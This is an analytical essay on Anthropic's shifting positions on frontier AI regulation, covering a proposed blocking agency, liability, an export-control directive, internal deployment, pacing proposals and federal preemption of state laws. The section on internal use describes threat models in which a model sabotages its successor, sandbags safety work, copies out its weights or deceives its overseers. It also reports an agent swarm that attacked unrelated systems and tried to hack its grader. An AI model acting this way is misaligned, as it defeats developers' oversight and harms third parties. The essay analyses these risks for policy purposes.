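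Anthropic made this forecast conditional, however, expecting stricter rules to make sense "when best practices are better established". In the framework, it writes that the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI is young and that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Amodei argues for acting now because the dangers have become clear, but people can recognize dangers without knowing how to measure them or which precautions work. Anthropic's own practice was hardly settled either, since its February risk report relied on a poorly designed staff survey for one of its main conclusions.

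The June design would not tell developers which precautions to take, and in that sense it is less prescriptive than the regime Anthropic forecast. An evaluator would need to judge only whether significant danger remained after those precautions, and it is easier to recognise a failed safeguard than to write rules for good ones. The design still depends on the evaluator's ability to measure risk, which Anthropic describes as immature.

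The main reason to call this a reversal is the agency proposed in Anthropic's 2026 framework. In July 2024, Anthropic wanted to eliminate the proposed Frontier Model Division and said that one advantage of its own plan was that it required no new agencies or rulemaking. The agency in the 2026 framework would do most of what the Division would have done, and some things the Division could not have done.

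| Task | Frontier Model Division, June 2024 draft | Agency, Anthropic's June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance certificates | Reviews them yearly | Receives them yearly |
| Outside assessors | Accredits auditors | Could license or rate evaluators |
| Scope of the rules | Updates compute thresholds yearly from 2027 | Reviews the criteria for covered developers at least yearly |
| Safety incidents | Receives reports within 72 hours | Receives reports within 15 days |
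| Enforcement | Advises the attorney general | Seeks civil penalties; could gain power to block models |

Anthropic doesn't say whether Congress should create this agency or give the work to an existing one. It could also argue that it objected only to a state agency. Anthropic wrote in its August 2024 letter that national security risks might in theory be best handled federally, and a federal body can call on the intelligence services and national laboratories. But Anthropic complained that the Division's field was immature, its mandate vague and its officials inexperienced and perhaps political, and all of this could be true of a federal agency.

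Anthropic reversed its position on whether an agency should have powers to act before harm occurs. The change looks less opportunistic because Anthropic had said in advance that it might make it. Its worry about officials is still reflected in the three safeguards. Its position on blocking models changed less than it first appears, because Anthropic had already concluded in August 2024, with reservations, that a bill allowing injunctions was probably worth having.

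The June proposal would be weaker than SB 1047 as passed if it included the options for court enforcement and limited agency discretion, because the bill would have let California's attorney general go to court using the state's own evidence, without an evaluator's finding. Without those options, the proposal would be stronger than the bill, because the agency could act alone and a judge would get involved only if the developer objected.

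### What happened to liability

The 2024 plan relied on lawsuits after a catastrophe, and the 2026 framework does not propose strengthening them. Anthropic asks only that obeying a federal law should not by itself give a company immunity or a presumption in its favour under state law. Victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law. They might have better evidence than before, since the developer would have published its risk reports and an evaluator its criticisms.

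But ordinary law leaves open the hard question of how far a developer is responsible when a customer uses its model to commit an atrocity. Anthropic's July 2024 amendment would have settled this by making the developer share liability when a defect in its safety plan had materially contributed. In August, Anthropic named that clarification among the bill's main benefits, but the company no longer asks any legislature for such a rule.

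Anthropic asks for less on liability in the June document than it did earlier, and gives no reason. The reason can't be that a blocking power makes liability unnecessary, because an agency can miss a danger, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason to keep looking after the agency has finished. Liability was already absent from the July 2025 post. A critic who suspects self-interest could fairly point out that Anthropic dropped the provision most likely to cost it a fortune after a disaster, but would also have to explain why it added a power that could stop its sales before one.

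### The voluntary review of 2 June

While Anthropic was finishing its framework, the Trump administration chose a lighter approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains that federal agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary way for developers to involve the government before releasing frontier models. The order also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws.

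McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* adds that, under the order, developers would share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access. Developers could refuse, because the order creates no licensing requirement, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes.

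The order is stricter than Anthropic's framework in one respect, because officials would see a model before even a handful of selected customers did, whereas the framework requires no outside check before release. It is otherwise weaker, because a developer could skip the review, and a bad result would give officials no new power to stop the model. Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step and said that Anthropic's proposal went further.

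### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later, the Commerce Department showed that the government could stop a model without any of this. It issued a directive that barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to switch both models off. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described it as an escalation in the use of export controls.

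Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. In the weeks before release, Anthropic had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations, which together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had also told the government of its plans and received approval. The government issued the directive despite this voluntary cooperation.

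Set against the three safeguards in Anthropic's framework, the directive does badly.

The order fails the requirement for court enforcement because the Commerce Department did not sue. Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophes would have allowed a sudden order, but only one that lapsed unless a court upheld it. Anthropic's statement mentioned no expiry date. Mowshowitz doubts that the exception would restrain anyone, because officials had just treated Fable 5 as an imminent danger when, in his view, it was not. By his count, they gave 90 minutes' notice. He is right that officials can easily claim a danger is imminent, but the deadline would still have helped. With a 14-day limit, for example, the government would have had to persuade a judge by 26 June or let the order lapse.

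The cabined discretion safeguard, which forbids officials from acting on their own assessment, would have ruled out the order more clearly. The government named none of the four violations, and Anthropic knew of no evaluator who had found a significant risk of catastrophe. As far as the public record shows, officials relied on their own assessment.

The order probably also fails the test of consistent treatment. Anthropic said that other companies' public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what had alarmed officials, yet the government restricted only Anthropic's models. The test, however, requires equal treatment for models of "equivalent capabilities", and Fable 5 was by most accounts more capable than GPT-5.5. The government could therefore argue that a stronger model needs stronger safeguards. A court would have to decide whether to compare the models as a whole or only the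 particular failure. Anthropic had no quick way to get a judge to decide this. It flew staff to Washington to negotiate, and by Mowshowitz's account the order was still in force a week later.

Restricting access by nationality is also hard to connect with the danger. Anthropic's framework would limit a deployed model only "as needed to reduce catastrophic risks". A nationality ban would have left an American criminal with access while blocking a foreign engineer at Anthropic who was working on the safeguards.

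Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that the directive might have been retribution for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If it was actual policy, he wrote, other laboratories would face the same restrictions, and developing frontier models would become unprofitable. He also thought Anthropic bore some responsibility because it had lobbied hardest for the government to take AI's dangers seriously. That lobbying may explain attitudes in Washington, but officials used existing powers, and Congress had enacted none of Anthropic's proposals.

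The framework's safeguards would bind the agency that enforces the new law, but nothing in Anthropic's text makes that law the only way to stop a model. The Commerce Department could therefore have sent the same letter even if Congress had adopted the framework in full. To prevent a repeat, Congress would also have to limit the older powers, either by requiring the same court review when officials use export controls against a deployed model or by making the new process the only way to block a model over the four listed risks.

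Congress had begun to consider similar limits on a different power. That June, the House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill would have added procedural and evidentiary requirements to one of the laws the Pentagon had used to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and would have barred the law's use as leverage in contract disputes. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned that if presidents use emergency powers carelessly, legislators will restrict them, and the powers may then be unavailable in a real AI emergency. Mowshowitz would rather the government had such powers with little interference, but thought officials could no longer expect that much trust.

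## Models used only inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, and may never release it. AI researchers call this internal deployment. Most of the rules in Anthropic's framework, like most of those in the state laws, take effect only when outsiders get access.

### Why use before release matters

A company's engineers are usually the first people to work with a new model, and part of their work is building the next one. The model can write training code, filter data and run experiments. If it does these tasks much faster than people can, the company could have a far more capable successor before anyone outside has tested the first model. Its staff might also struggle to check so much work.

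The model might also act against its developer. If training has given it goals its developer did not intend, it could plant flaws in its successor, deliberately do safety research badly, or copy its own weights to a computer outside the company's control. A model that helps with research has good opportunities to do this because it needs access to code and computing clusters that no customer would get.

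Outsiders also learn less about a model used only inside the company, because it has no record of public use like the one METR relied on for Opus 4.6. Such a model can still cause harm outside the company, as the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 showed.

### What the June text covers

In June 2026 Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that Anthropic's proposals "entirely ignore internal development and deployment of frontier models". He called this one of the main ways things could go wrong, especially if the internal models are superintelligent agents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, thought it unclear whether the blocking power covered internal use, where he thinks most of the risk lies.

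Mowshowitz is wrong about disclosure. Anthropic would require the half-yearly risk report to cover "any substantially riskier models the developer deploys internally", as well as everything it serves to outsiders. The independent evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models, with no exception for unreleased ones. A developer would also have to report a model that deceived it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such deception could easily happen before the model is released.

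These duties have gaps. The developer decides whether an internal model is "substantially riskier", and Anthropic gives no test for this. A developer that started using a much stronger model internally just after a report could also wait almost six months to describe it publicly. The developer would not have to publish a system card, because the model is unreleased.

Greenblatt's complaint is stronger. Anthropic's possible remedies all concern deploying models, and the violation that concerns danger itself applies to models "as deployed". Whether these provisions cover a model used only by a company's own staff therefore depends on whether that use counts as deployment.

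The framework can be read either way on whether the power to block deployment covers models used only inside the company. Its section on risk reports mentions models that a developer "deploys internally", so Anthropic evidently thinks "deploy" can include internal use. The remedy for extreme cases would restrict "usage of, and access to" a model, which could include use by employees. But SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. If Congress copied that definition, the power to block would not apply to a model that only employees used. In his June essay, Amodei wrote of blocking or reversing a model's release. Anthropic's summary of how its developer rules address loss of control and automated research lists testing, incident reports and security, but not the blocking power.

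Suppose a developer uses a new model only for its own research, and the evaluator concludes that the model is probably sabotaging safety work. The agency could seek to restrict the model under the broad reading of "deployment". Under the narrow reading, it could do nothing about the model itself, although the evaluator could publish the finding.

Neither reading covers training, so an agency that obtained a ban on further deployments could not stop the developer from training a larger model in the meantime. Mowshowitz is therefore right about development, at least regarding the power to stop it. The gap is odd because automated research is one of Anthropic's four listed risks and arises mainly inside AI companies.

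### SB 53 and Anthropic's earlier requests

California's SB 53 requires more on internal use than Anthropic called for in 2025. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A July 2025 draft would have required developers to publish their assessments of this risk, but the final law only requires them to send the state confidential summaries, usually every three months. The state therefore gets information sooner than it would under Anthropic's June proposal, though it has no power to stop the internal use it learns about. The public would learn more from Anthropic's risk reports than it does under SB 53.

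SB 1047 would have gone much further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to have a safety protocol before they began training, and would have banned them from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The attorney general could have sought an injunction for any violation, so California could have asked a judge to stop a company from using its own model. Anthropic said little about internal use in its two letters on the bill, though the version it cautiously favoured in August 2024 still contained the ban on using such models.

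Anthropic's July 2025 proposal tied its main duties to deployment and had no equivalent of the risk report. The June 2026 framework goes further on disclosure, but it asks for less during training than Amodei did in 2023, when he called for tests at checkpoints.

### September 2026: a call to slow down

Three months after the frameworks came out, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Both of his reasons concern what happens before release. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. He wrote that it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

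The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

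He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argued that researchers can learn much about these problems from current models, so even an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require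 it of other companies.

Embedded evaluators would fix a weakness in the June design, in which the evaluator starts from the developer's own report. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that, however long those reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator working among the staff has a better chance of noticing an omission.

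### The October draft bill

Anthropic's lobbying was slower to change. In October the press obtained a draft federal bill that the company had shared with some congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the June framework into legislative language. He said it left out some ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay, partly because they were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's explanation and considers it a very bad sign that Anthropic was still offering such a draft in September.

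The draft would have let the government block a model's "release or use", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). "Use" could include internal use, which would settle the doubt about the June text. But the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A model that secretly plants flaws in its successor might never meet that test, because the harm would come months later and from a different model.

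Drawing on other press reports, Chen (2026) writes in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, that only biological weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks could justify a block. Automated research was therefore no longer a separate ground. Chen adds that the draft would have stopped other federal agencies from halting a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use on their own authority. However, Cimino said the blocking power did not replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls.

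Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft arguably made it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised revisions.

### The November essay

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which he called "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". He again rejected a complete pause, but asked for much of what the June framework lacked.

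| | SB 53 | Anthropic, June 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Confidential summaries on internal use, every three months by default | Public report every six months, covering substantially riskier internal models | Each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally |
| Outside access | None required | Evaluator gets the most capable models | Embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access |
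| Power to stop internal use | None | Unclear | Yes |
| Power to stop training | None | None | Yes |
| Limit on using a new model to build the next | None | None | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |

Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. It would have to follow a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This answers Greenblatt's question, but only as a principle in an essay.

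The waiting period would apply to a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. If a company finished training such a model on 1 March, a 60-day wait would keep the company from using it to improve future frontier models until 30 April. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei meant the rule to separate the mundane uses of AI that have been common at these companies for years from what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors with no human involvement or understanding.

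The rule would be hard to write. A developer could make its improvements in small steps and say that none was "significantly" greater. If it sold the new model during the wait, a rival laboratory might use it for the research that the developer had to postpone. Without embedded evaluators, inspectors would also find it hard to tell whether an engineer was using the model for capability research.

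Anthropic adopted a weaker version voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a model that "advances the frontier" to improve later ones. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

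Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median results from a model with very wide uncertainty:

- A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.
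- Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the same milestones by about two and four weeks.
- The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

The last figure is so small because the company's research continues during the delay. A six-week delay may cost Anthropic a good deal commercially while giving the world very little extra time.

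Lifland supported the risk assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators. He also wanted the government to have the blocking power, although he expected disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is immature. His main disagreement was about scale, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was also critical, calling the safety standard that Anthropic sets for others to match "woefully inadequate".

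These later events mostly support the critics who said in June that Anthropic had left too much out. Amodei could fairly answer that the summer's acceleration and the Hugging Face incident were new evidence, but Anthropic already recognized the danger in June, when it listed automated research as a catastrophic risk.

### Sacks's reply, and the answers to it

Sacks had responded to the September essay by asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Anthropic's own delays support his point about permission, since they show that a company can slow down alone. But a company can't make its rivals do the same, and Amodei had already written in September that some useful forms of coordination between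 companies are legally difficult without government support.

Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of what leading models use, so it could impose costs on smaller developers and help richer laboratories. Mowshowitz had predicted in June that people would react to the number and miss the condition that a developer must also have large AI revenue or research spending. He suggested raising the threshold to 10²⁶ or dropping it. The financial condition addresses Sacks's objection only if legislators keep it in any law based on the November plan.

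The waiting period fits the capture theory poorly, because it most disadvantages the company with the strongest unreleased model, which may well be Anthropic. It could still protect the leading companies as a group by slowing a challenger about to overtake them. OpenAI's leaders took a similar position within hours of Amodei's essay. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that they wanted companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and that OpenAI had also delayed its next flagship model. Both companies would be giving the government the power to stop their most valuable research, which a company seeking only protection from competitors would have little reason to offer. Two of the largest companies asking for the same rules will still look like collusion to someone who already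 suspects them.

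## State laws and federal preemption

Amodei's November plan needs an act of Congress. For now, most of the binding American rules written to address catastrophic AI risk are state laws, mainly those of California, New York and Illinois. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass all three, though the company has always said it would prefer a federal law.

A cynic could read this as a strategy in which a company encourages states to pass differing laws, complains about the differences, and then asks Congress to replace them with one mild national rule. The best test of that reading is how strong a federal law would have to be before Anthropic would accept it overriding state laws. Anthropic raised that standard sharply in June 2026, but seemed to have lowered it again in a draft bill that the press obtained four months later.

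### Federal law first, states as a backstop

In October 2024, soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic said it would ideally prefer federal legislation. It argued that federal rules would be uniform, could draw on the government's knowledge of bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and would help American negotiators deal with other countries. But it feared that Congress would be too slow, so it wanted to pursue federal and state regulation at the same time, with state regulation as "a backstop if necessary". It said federal regulation could pre-empt state regulation, but did not say how strong the federal version would need to be.

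In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times on 5 June. According to Ars Technica's *In 10 years, all bets are off*, he sympathized with the worry that inconsistent state laws could burden companies or weaken the United States against China. But he called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world fundamentally within two years. He wanted a national transparency standard instead. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies, although no federal statute required them to.

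Amodei objected mainly because Congress would have stopped the states from acting before it had any plan of its own. Summify's *Don't Freeze State AI Laws Without Federal Standards* summarises an interview in which he said this would leave a dangerous vacuum. He also criticised a Tennessee bill because he thought its drafters had misunderstood what AI can do. At the time, he was open to a well-designed federal standard that overrode state law everywhere.

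On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ban on state AI regulation. States were already working on frontier AI bills, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared three of them: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, arguing that without the law, laboratories with increasingly powerful models would face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Amodei wrote in a December 2026 post on X that Anthropic had earlier produced a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to the bill. He said the bill's authors then had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reproduces the post in Chinese.

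The legislative record is consistent with the claim of compromise. The California Assembly's analysis includes a tenfold cut in the maximum penalty among the changes and lists Anthropic as a supporter of the bill. Legislators also added a small state preemption provision, which stops California cities and counties from regulating frontier models separately.

*Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major technology company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53. Anthropic published the plan on 19 December 2025, the day New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. In the accompanying post, Anthropic asked for a federal transparency framework "to ensure consistency across the country". The post did not mention preemption or New York, even though New York's law was about to make state rules less consistent.

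Illinois then passed a law that Amodei described in his December 2026 post as the strongest of its kind in the country. He wrote that Anthropic had played a key role in passing it.

### The clause of June 2026

In the Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic said that Congress should not preempt state law unless a new federal law would be at least as strict as the "strongest measures proposed in this framework". Until then, it said, states should keep full authority to legislate.

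Even a federal law that passed this test could override state laws only on functions Congress had expressly chosen to take over. Anthropic's examples are testing for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators, and closely related reporting duties. On the launch page, Anthropic wrote that preemption should be "surgical" and named child safety and consumer protection as matters for the states.

In the rest of the clause, Anthropic wants to stop courts from inferring preemption that Congress never wrote down and have them resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. If Congress took over testing and reporting, and a state then required AI companies to label chatbots that talk to children, a company could not argue that the federal law preempted all state regulation of AI.

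A developer could not use its federal compliance records as a defense if somebody sued. It might pass every required evaluation and still face a negligence claim under state law after an attack.

The clause is narrower than much of what policymakers in Washington were discussing, but the functions Anthropic lists are also the main subject of the state laws it had supported. A qualifying federal law could therefore override most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

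### If Congress copied SB 53

If Congress enacted SB 53 word for word and added a clause overriding every state law on catastrophic AI risk, New York would lose its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and developers nationwide would have 15 days.

Anthropic's December 2025 position would probably have justified a federal SB 53 that displaced New York's rule. Anthropic had asked for a public safety framework, system cards, whistleblower protections, flexible standards and an exemption for smaller developers, and a federal SB 53 would have delivered nearly all of these. Anthropic also wanted consistency, which is hard to achieve if New York keeps a different deadline. But it did not say in December that the federal standard should displace state law, and a federal minimum that left New York's rule in place would also have made the country more uniform.

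A federal law that only matched SB 53 would not meet the June text's first condition for preemption, so the question of which functions to override would not arise. SB 53 doesn't require an independent evaluator or a public risk report every six months, and it gives no agency the power to block a model on the grounds Anthropic describes. Its compute threshold is also ten times higher than Anthropic's. On this point, Anthropic clearly went further in June than it had six months before.

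A third possible law, with every provision Anthropic lists as "recommended" but no power to block models, is harder to judge. Anthropic lists the blocking power only as a set of possible approaches. If that power is among the "strongest measures proposed", Congress has not done enough and the states keep their authority. But Anthropic also wrote that legislators could begin with a lighter approach, and a company that wanted preemption could quote that line. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by naming the provisions a federal law must contain.

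A second weakness is that Anthropic measures the federal law only against its own framework, not against the state laws that would disappear. The framework lacks, for example, the two states' 24-hour emergency warning and their duties for smaller frontier developers. Congress could therefore pass a law that matches the framework and satisfies the clause but gives the public less protection on those points than it has now.

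### The bargain already before Congress

On 4 June 2026, six days before Anthropic published its frameworks, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Your AI Reference (2026), the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop advanced models, but states could still regulate how people use them. In return, the largest developers would face binding federal audits.

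The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules for frontier models closely followed the approach in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, recounts that Trahan had signed on partly because of Mythos.

Anthropic wrote on the launch page that the blocking power it wanted went beyond anything then proposed in Congress, so on a strict reading of its June clause, the draft did not justify preemption. The draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The June clause would have left that law in place, because training data is not on Anthropic's list of functions and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

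Obernolte and Trahan asked less of the states in one respect, because their freeze would end after three years, while Anthropic's clause has no expiry date. If federal rules became outdated, states could legislate again once the freeze ended, but under Anthropic's clause they would have to wait for Congress to act.

### The case for one national rule

President Trump's call for Congress to supersede state rules went further than Anthropic's June clause. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) covered the two positions together, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called the clause "a direct shot" at the White House.

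In an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump argued that fifty different sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their own borders. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules but not child safety laws.

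There is a good argument for federal preemption, and it is strongest for the models Anthropic is worried about. A developer trains one frontier model and releases it across the country, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for everybody, including people who can't vote there. The danger that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is also national, and the agencies with the relevant secrets are federal, as Anthropic pointed out in 2024.

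Differing state laws cause more trouble in an emergency. If a model escaped its developer's control and injured someone, the company's engineers would be trying to contain it within hours. Meanwhile, its lawyers would have to compare definitions of an incident and prepare separate reports for California and New York, due at different times. If ten more states passed similar laws, the lawyers would have ten more sets of definitions to compare, and the extra work would not make anyone safer.

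Responding to Amodei's 2025 article, technology policy analyst Matthew Mittelsteadt told Reason that fifty state transparency laws could "actually make models less legible", since readers would have to piece together many overlapping reports. He thought a national transparency rule was "absolutely the way to go". Neil Chilson added that the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency, to audits, liability and sometimes criminal penalties.

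Anthropic concedes much of this, but it wants Congress to agree on a national rule before removing the state rules. Otherwise Congress could remove them and then fail to agree on a replacement, which is what Amodei feared from the 2025 ban. On cost, Anthropic can say that its preferred thresholds exempt almost every start-up and that New York amended its law to resemble California's. Frontier developers currently face only a small patchwork of state laws.

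The differences among state laws may not stay small, however. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that seemingly minor disagreements over definitions and scope can become serious obstacles to legislation. Anthropic is also adding to the differences. Within seven months of asking for consistency, it was urging states to go beyond the laws they had just passed.

The best defence of this is that state laws give Congress a reason to act. LawAI explained that a new moratorium would need votes from Democratic senators, seven at the time, to overcome a filibuster, so its supporters would have to offer something in exchange. When state legislatures are active, preemption is more valuable to the industry, and Congress can ask for more in return. That is a sensible negotiating strategy, though companies must follow inconsistent rules until the negotiation ends.

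### Money and state campaigns

Anthropic also spent money on this dispute, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a super PAC that supports AI safety and regulation, according to a Fortune (2025) article updated early in 2026. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Public First Action directly opposed super PACs funded by investors in OpenAI.

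Amodei described the spending in December as part of a mostly defensive campaign. He wrote that Anthropic had resisted several attempts at preemption, helped fund opposition to the industry group Leading the Future, and tried to get at least some state laws passed. He thinks this is partly why some parts of the government were hostile to the company.

By July 2026 Anthropic was pushing states to adopt tougher rules. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told WIRED that the transparency laws of 2025 had been an important start, but that disclosure and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient safety measures" for the strongest models. Anthropic had made the same argument in its June framework, which it wrote mainly for the federal government but encouraged states to adapt.

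The results so far are mixed:

- In Illinois, SB 315 became law in July 2026.
- In Massachusetts, the Senate passed a bill that Fernandez said "raises the bar on AI safety", and it went to a conference committee of legislators. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI objected to the AI provisions and suggested a requirement like the one in Illinois. The safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project sided with Anthropic.
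- In Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana, Amodei says that the passage of SB 53 allowed Anthropic to advance bills stronger than SB 53. He does not say that any of them became law.

Fernandez said Anthropic thinks that only the federal government, not the states, should have the power to block an unsafe model, though he called this an evolving conversation. This would leave states with less power than SB 1047, which Anthropic cautiously supported in August 2024 and which would have let California ask a court to stop a model. The position is also in some tension with the June clause, which says that states should keep full authority until Congress passes a strong law, because Anthropic doesn't want states to use that authority to block models, the strongest measure in its own framework.

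Fernandez's reason may be that one state shouldn't be able to switch off a model for the whole country. The previous month's export control directive had also given Anthropic an example of an official order issued without a fair process. But if Congress does nothing, nobody will have the power to switch off a model nationwide.

WIRED reporter Maxwell Zeff raised two doubts about the campaign. When Fernandez said it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching $500 million in annual revenue, Zeff replied that Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral had each raised billions of dollars and might get there fairly soon. Zeff also noted that AI companies had put far less effort into state laws on the issues voters mention most often, such as jobs, data centres and chatbots' effects on children. Fernandez said Anthropic was discussing those issues with legislators. In its June clause,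 Anthropic defends the states' right to pass child safety laws, but by WIRED's account it had mounted no comparable campaign for them.

### The October draft

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had privately pitched to Congress reached the press in October. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

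That was only partly true of preemption. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, that would stop states from imposing their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation. States would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and companies' use of AI. These provisions resemble the June list. But Hashim reports that the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the Obernolte and Trahan bill would not do.

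| State rule | June clause, once Congress passes a strong enough law | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Safety disclosure and incident reports | Falls if Congress names this function | Falls |
| Evaluation of models | Falls if Congress names this function | Falls |
| Suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Stands unless Congress names this function | Falls |
| Child safety and consumer protection | Stands | Stands |
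| Liability under state common law | Stands | Stands |

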